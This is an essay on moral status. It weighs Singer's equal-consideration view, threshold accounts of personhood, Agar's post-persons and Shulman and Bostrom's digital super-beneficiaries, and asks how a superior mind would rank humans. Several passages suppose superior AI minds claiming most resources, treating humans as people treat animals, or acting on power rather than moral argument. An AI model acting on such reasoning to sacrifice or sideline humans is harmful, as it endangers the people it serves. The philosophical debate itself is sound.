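Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, denies that intelligence decides whose interests count. On Singer's view, as Arneson (1999) describes it in *What, if Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, if a rat and a child would suffer equally from a toothache, both toothaches count the same, and if the rat would suffer slightly more, policy should favour the rat. This view requires a being to have conscious experiences, but not intelligence, in order to have interests.

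Singer has two objections to using intelligence as the test of moral status. First, as Jeremy Bentham had already pointed out, a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, so a test that excludes all animals will also exclude some humans. Second, people differ in intelligence. If being more intelligent than chimpanzees gives humans a higher status, it is hard to see why more intelligent people would not also have a higher status than other people.

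In 1993 Singer and the philosopher Paola Cavalieri launched the Great Ape Project, which called for great apes to have rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. Courts have occasionally gone some way towards this. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, ruled that a chimpanzee named Cecilia was a subject with rights, not a thing, and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil.

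Singer's principle supports the project, since an ape has a strong interest in not living in a small cage. But the principle applies to rats as well, and campaigners who single out apes usually stress how much ape minds resemble ours. That argument may persuade judges, but it still makes moral status depend on mental ability and only lowers the threshold. A superior mind that reasoned this way would protect the beings most like itself, which might not include humans.

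Equal consideration of interests also protects humans less than it first appears. Singer lets people favour a child over a rat when the child has more at stake, such as the chance to learn arithmetic. Arneson replies that a creative genius has richer interests than an ordinary person, so Singer's reasoning brings back some of the elitism he wanted to avoid. A superior mind might have richer interests still, and the same reasoning could then favour it over humans.

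### Stronger interests without a higher status

Nozick invented the "utility monster", a being that always gains more from a sacrifice than its victims lose, as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people could one day build something close to it. They distinguish between a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than a human out of the same resources, and a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than a human. A super-patient's interests would count for more than equally strong human interests, while a super-beneficiary would have a stronger claim to resources even if its moral status were the same as ours.

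A machine could become a super-beneficiary in many ways, provided that it is conscious or can have interests for some other reason. It might think thousands of times faster than a human and so live through thousands of years in one. It might also need little energy to run. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then provide either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, and a government that counted all lives equally would have a strong reason to give it to the machines.

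Digital minds could also copy themselves. If each copy received the same basic income as a person, the payments would have to shrink as the population grew, until they could support a digital mind but not a human. Ordinary principles of fairness could therefore impoverish humans even if no one ranked machines above them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could do well too, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth. If the economy were a million times larger than today's, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what all of humanity has now.

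The agreement would be hard to maintain once machines greatly outnumber people. One solution would be to build machines that want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about designing a mind to consent. Many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to do the same to their children.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) shows that similar arithmetic could put humanity below insects. There are about 10^19 insects. If each can feel a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person, together they can feel as much as 10^13 people, which is more than 1,000 times the human population. This calculation doesn't depend on intelligence. The paper reviews three recent books on animal and AI minds, and finds that each makes arguments that seem to require a radical demotion of humanity but then proposes only modest reforms. It doesn't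 say whether people should accept the demotion or treat it as proof that one of the principles behind it is wrong.

### Why the line would fall just below humans

Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) treats personhood as a threshold, a position that Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) sets out in order to attack. A being qualifies as a person if it can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability. Everyone above the threshold has the same status, however well they reason. This offers a way out of the dilemma, because humans could outrank apes without a superior mind outranking humans.

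Arneson asks why the ranking should stop at the threshold. He imagines a moral theory in which taller is better and anyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters that much, someone seven feet tall should outrank someone who barely reaches six. The philosopher John Rawls proposed such a threshold, based on the capacities to form an idea of a good life and to have a sense of justice. He never said how much of either capacity a being needs.

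Moral status might rest on a feature that does not come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt suggested that only persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act, as when a smoker wants the desire to quit to be stronger than the desire to smoke. Arneson replies by imagining deer that are ordinary except that, in the mating season, they briefly feel revulsion at their desire to graze and want it to stop. These deer meet Frankfurt's condition, but hardly anyone would call them persons. A feature that a being either has or lacks may therefore be too trivial to matter morally.

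The line also looks convenient for the people who drew it, because it places all of them above all the animals they eat. Shulman and Bostrom similarly find it a little suspicious that human-sized minds would happen to be the best at turning resources into moral status.

There is a fairly good reply to this suspicion. The first species on a planet that can argue about right and wrong will probably be only slightly more capable than it has to be. Bostrom made a similar argument about technology. If moral status depends on the capacity to exchange reasons, we should expect the line to be not far below us. This explains why there might be a line there, but it doesn't rule out another line higher up.

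Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities are a harder problem for the threshold view. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel mentions two ways to include disabled people. Either the threshold is low enough for them to pass it, or they have full status because they belong to humanity. Some apes might also pass a threshold that low. If belonging to the right group is enough, a superior mind could say the same about its own group.

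### A status above persons

Buchanan doubts that a moral status higher than a person's makes sense, partly because persons are already inviolable. Jeff McMahan argued in 2009 that inviolability has degrees. As Agar explains, most people would accept the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear plant if nothing else could save a town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 10,000 others, but not to save 100. A being would have a higher status than a person if it were wrong to kill it even to save 10,000 people.

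Agar also thinks the threshold at personhood could be what Thomas Douglas calls a weak one, where moderate improvements make no difference to moral status but very large ones do. In a language school, for example, students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all humans could have the same moral status even if there is a higher one.

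Agar argues that there is probably a moral status above that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks it unlikely that persons have the highest status. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where people generalise from one inhabited planet, and thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three observed statuses.

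The argument that a superior mind would have a higher moral status than persons is weak because it extrapolates from only two steps, from things that feel nothing to sheep and from sheep to persons, and the second is disputed. On Singer's view, the only step is from things that feel nothing to beings that feel something, so a superior mind would have the same status as a sheep.

Agar argues that nobody can describe a moral status above that of persons because it would depend on a kind of thinking that humans cannot do, and so could not properly understand. He proposes that we defer to superior minds if they are sincere, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. But unlike the mathematicians, a superior mind would gain something if he believed it, namely the right to use him. Its sincerity would not show that it was right, since people who ranked other races below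 their own were often sincere.

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating "post-persons", his term for beings with a higher moral status than ours. He has in mind humans enhanced through biotechnology or cybernetics. He expects them to find many occasions when they could rightly sacrifice people for an important benefit, as medical researchers now sacrifice monkeys. He doubts that people would get much in return. Even if monkeys had suffered in the research behind an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease, doctors would not give it to a monkey until every human patient had received it. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so humans can avoid their moral claims by not creating them.

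Douglas (2012, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. If post-persons cured most diseases, for example, an ordinary person might accept a small risk of being sacrificed in exchange for a much longer life. Agar's monkey example shows that such a bargain is not guaranteed, but not that it is impossible.

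### Intelligence without feeling

All of this may be irrelevant if a superior mind feels nothing. People often treat intelligence in familiar animals as a rough sign of sentience, the capacity to feel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that AI systems, whose minds are built so differently, may have one without the other. A machine could then be far better than humans at science and strategy yet feel nothing. On Singer's view, it would have no interests, and its moral status would be lower than that of a chimpanzee or a rat.

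Philosophers who base moral status on reasoning could still grant high status to an intelligent machine that cannot suffer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave this possibility open, and think that an AI system might deserve moral concern for a form of intelligence very different from ours. The question does not arise in the ape comparison, because both humans and other apes can suffer.

It may also be unclear how many beings there are. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If every person counts equally, how much the monster counts depends on whether it is one person, a hundred or something in between, and there may be no correct answer.

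### What a superior mind would do

Even if a superior mind ought to respect humans, it might not. According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. A forum post, *quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence*, discusses this thesis alongside how humans treat less intelligent animals. Nozick concluded in 1974 that the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat does not justify killing animals for it, but most Americans still eat meat. A sound argument for human rights would protect people only if the superior mind cared about such arguments, or if something else made it act as if it did.

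A mind might also be entitled to use humans and still leave them alone, because it had no use for them or because its makers had given it other aims. Russell fears a machine with a badly specified objective, whereas Agar assumes that enhanced humans will treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, and fears that this treatment would harm them. If Agar's argument about status also holds for machines, a machine built to do whatever is morally right would be dangerous to humans, and Russell's proposed machines, which try to find out what people want, would be safer.

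Humans might also decide to take their own side, whatever their rank. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that humans can reasonably care more about each other even though they have no special importance to the universe. One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay imagines cows that mutate into brilliant inventors and plot to trade places with humans in the food chain, and doubts that anyone would feel morally bound to let them. Such loyalty could justify resisting a superior mind or refusing to build one. But a superior mind could be loyal to its own kind too, and the outcome would then depend on power instead of moral status.
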